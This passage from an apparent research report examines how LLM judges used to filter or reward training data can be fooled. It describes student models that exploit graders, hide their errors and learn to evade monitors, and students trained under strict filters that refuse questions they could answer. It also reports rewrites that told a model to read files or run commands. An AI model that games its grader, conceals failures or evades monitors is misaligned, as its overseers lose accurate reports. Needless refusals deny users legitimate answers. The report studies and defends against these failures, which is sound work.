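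The comparison should also include the student's score before training. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the model averaged 0.405 across five benchmarks before training, 0.421 after training on 1,181 filtered trajectories, and 0.205 after training on the same number of unfiltered ones. Filtering roughly doubled the final score, but mostly by preventing a large loss, since training on the filtered data added little.

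Detecting small differences also requires repeated runs. If two students each solve about 30% of 500 problems and their results are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.9 points. Testing both students on the same problems reduces this error, but one run of each still can't reliably show a gain of two points.

### Grading with a verifier that didn't choose the data

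In Wu and colleagues' comparison with random selection, the judge that selected the training data also graded the students' process. A run passed only if it scored well on both process and result. The average process score was 0.125 to 0.162 higher than the random control's, and the average result score, from a separate grader, was 0.084 to 0.090 higher. The improvement therefore isn't limited to what the selecting judge favors, but the pass rate probably exaggerates it.

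*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge that plays no part in training. One of its measures covers the test cases where the new model's answer gets a higher training reward than the old model's. It is the share of those new answers that the outside judge labels as reward hacking. A high share means the apparent improvements are largely exploits. Developers could apply the same measure to a filter by replacing the training reward with the selecting judge's scores.

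Choosing an outside judge from a different model family is sensible but may change little. *BAITBENCH* (2026) had Claude and GPT judges look for reward hacking in 1,258 agent runs and tested whether each was more lenient toward its own family. Both estimated effects were below three percentage points, and neither was clearly different from zero. The two judges disagreed more when the evidence was less clear. They agreed on 98.3% of a Claude agent's runs on one kind of task, but only 85% on another. Judges on a panel also make many of the same errors, and Liu and colleagues' student models fooled an outside judge too.

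Human labels can correct a judge's pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical testing, which in this report's notation is

good share = (pass rate − ψ) / (φ − ψ)

The calendar filter passed 35.8% of its pool, which gives an estimate that 30% of the attempts were good, matching the true share. With 100 labelled good attempts and 100 labelled bad ones, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then using the rest where they reduce the uncertainty most.

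This correction can be badly wrong after training, because the student may fail in different ways from the teacher. In the earlier example of a student that learned to hide errors, φ was 90% and ψ was 32.5% before training. With those rates and the later pass rate of 90.5%, the formula gives a good share of 101%, when the true share was 50%. The true ψ had risen to 91%, because nearly all the student's remaining failures were ones the judge couldn't detect. Developers therefore need new labels for the student's work.

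Yue and Vance advise counting refusals separately for each kind of question after training, because averages hid the loss of the former-state capitals.

### Stricter thresholds and human review

Raising the threshold is the simplest fix, but it can leave some bad examples in. *DKL* (2026) used a Llama judge to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those that scored 10. This removed more than a quarter of all the pairs, but only 71% of those that people had identified as badly formed.

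A stricter threshold can also do more harm than good, and the best threshold depends on the student. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a student's true score was 100 if it answered everything correctly and 50 if it always abstained. Llama scored 80.7 before training and 81.7 after training with the judge at its default threshold. When the judge accepted only 50% of the untrained student's answers, Llama scored 74.3 and refused 88% of the former-state capitals it had known. At 35%, it scored 69.0. Qwen knew fewer answers and had more to gain from caution. It scored 65.5, 70.4 and 66.9 at the same three settings (the middle figure leaves out a run in which it stopped answering).

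Human review of borderline cases saves some of the good work that a strict threshold would discard. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes a recipe for cybersecurity models in which people review ambiguous trajectories. Of the trajectories that solved their task, 85% were clear accepts, 9% went to review and 6% were clear rejects. But reviewers never see the mistakes the judge makes with high confidence. If the calendar judge confidently accepts all 20 exploits, none reaches a reviewer, so reviewers should also check random samples of confident accepts.

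*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) proposes estimating each verifier's φ and ψ continuously as true outcomes become known. When a verifier's φ/ψ drifts towards 1, the system gives it less weight, brings in new ones and abstains more often. The evidence comes from a simulation, not from a trained student.

### Fixed checks above the judge

Wahi reached a more drastic conclusion after running systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions and a judge approves the changes. These systems don't train a student, but like a filter, they repeatedly select whatever scores best.

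One of the judges rated the quality of code in 54 software directories. At first, 46.3% of its scores exactly matched the reference scores. After four rounds of adding clearer definitions, score limits and extra reasoning steps, 42.6% did. In the sixth round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that rewording a judge's instructions achieves little, and lets a judge reject a change that passes fixed checks but not approve one that fails them.

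These systems logged 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 iterations. Fixed checks on the text stopped six changes, including three that told a model to read files or run commands. Another six passed both the fixed checks and the judge but made results worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Only rerunning the tests exposed these six. The remaining one came from a planted impossible case. For a filter, the closest equivalent to rerunning the tests is to train a student on the selected data and compare it with a control.

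A developer could apply this ordering to the calendar bug by dropping every attempt that edits the test files, however the judge rates it. That rule would catch deleted tests but not code that suppresses the error. It would also discard a correct fix that adds a useful test.

Fixed programs can also cause failures. In an early version of Wahi's system, a rewrite replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped returning scores. A fixed program then filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Since most human scores were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the placeholder as the best rubric.

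### Retraining on known exploits

Developers who have found an exploit can train the judge to reject it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a reward model for counselling conversations. The model was originally trained on about 30,000 comparisons by psychologists. They added about 15,000 pairs in which a highly rated reply with no known exploits was preferred to a reply with at least one.

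A new student trained with this judge again improved at first on an outside benchmark, then got worse while its reward kept rising. Most of the exploits it found were new. The judge's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so that test didn't reveal the problem. Retraining may work better for a filter that passes once over a fixed pool, because the student can't search for new exploits.

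Baldo and colleagues' alternative is to add penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the student's answers with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can write one new penalty. A smaller judge then checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

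| Benchmark | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, end | With penalties, best | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval (counselling) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench (creative writing) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

GLM-5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the new method. When Kimi-K3 graded the same students, the final scores were 3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them, a larger gap than under GLM-5.2's grading.

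Penalties reduced the known habits but did not eliminate them. At the end of training, counselling replies averaged just under two of the listed habits with penalties and more than four without. The method can act only after a habit has appeared, and a judge must check every answer. Wong and colleagues' student models learned to evade monitors that penalised them, so an outside grader also needs to confirm any fall in detected habits.

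### When a test set wears out

Each time developers use labelled examples to choose between versions of a judge, those examples become a less reliable test of the version they choose. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 directories until it matched 80% of the human scores. On all 54 directories, it matched 51.9%. If the 54 include the original 15, it matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the drop may be because a model, rather than people, supplied the reference scores for those 39.

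The same problem weakens the evidence from the six rounds. The rise from 46.3% to 51.9% is a difference of three of the 54 directories. If six equally good judges made independent errors on 54 items, the best would beat their average by about 8.6 points by chance. The best of Wahi's six versions beat the average by 5.9. Versions of one judge tend to make the same errors, so the gap expected by chance is smaller than 8.6, but the gain could still be chance.

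Developers can set aside some labelled examples before tuning and look only at the overall score on them. Wahi did this with 100 cases. Performance rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general, but a gain of 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two more correct answers.
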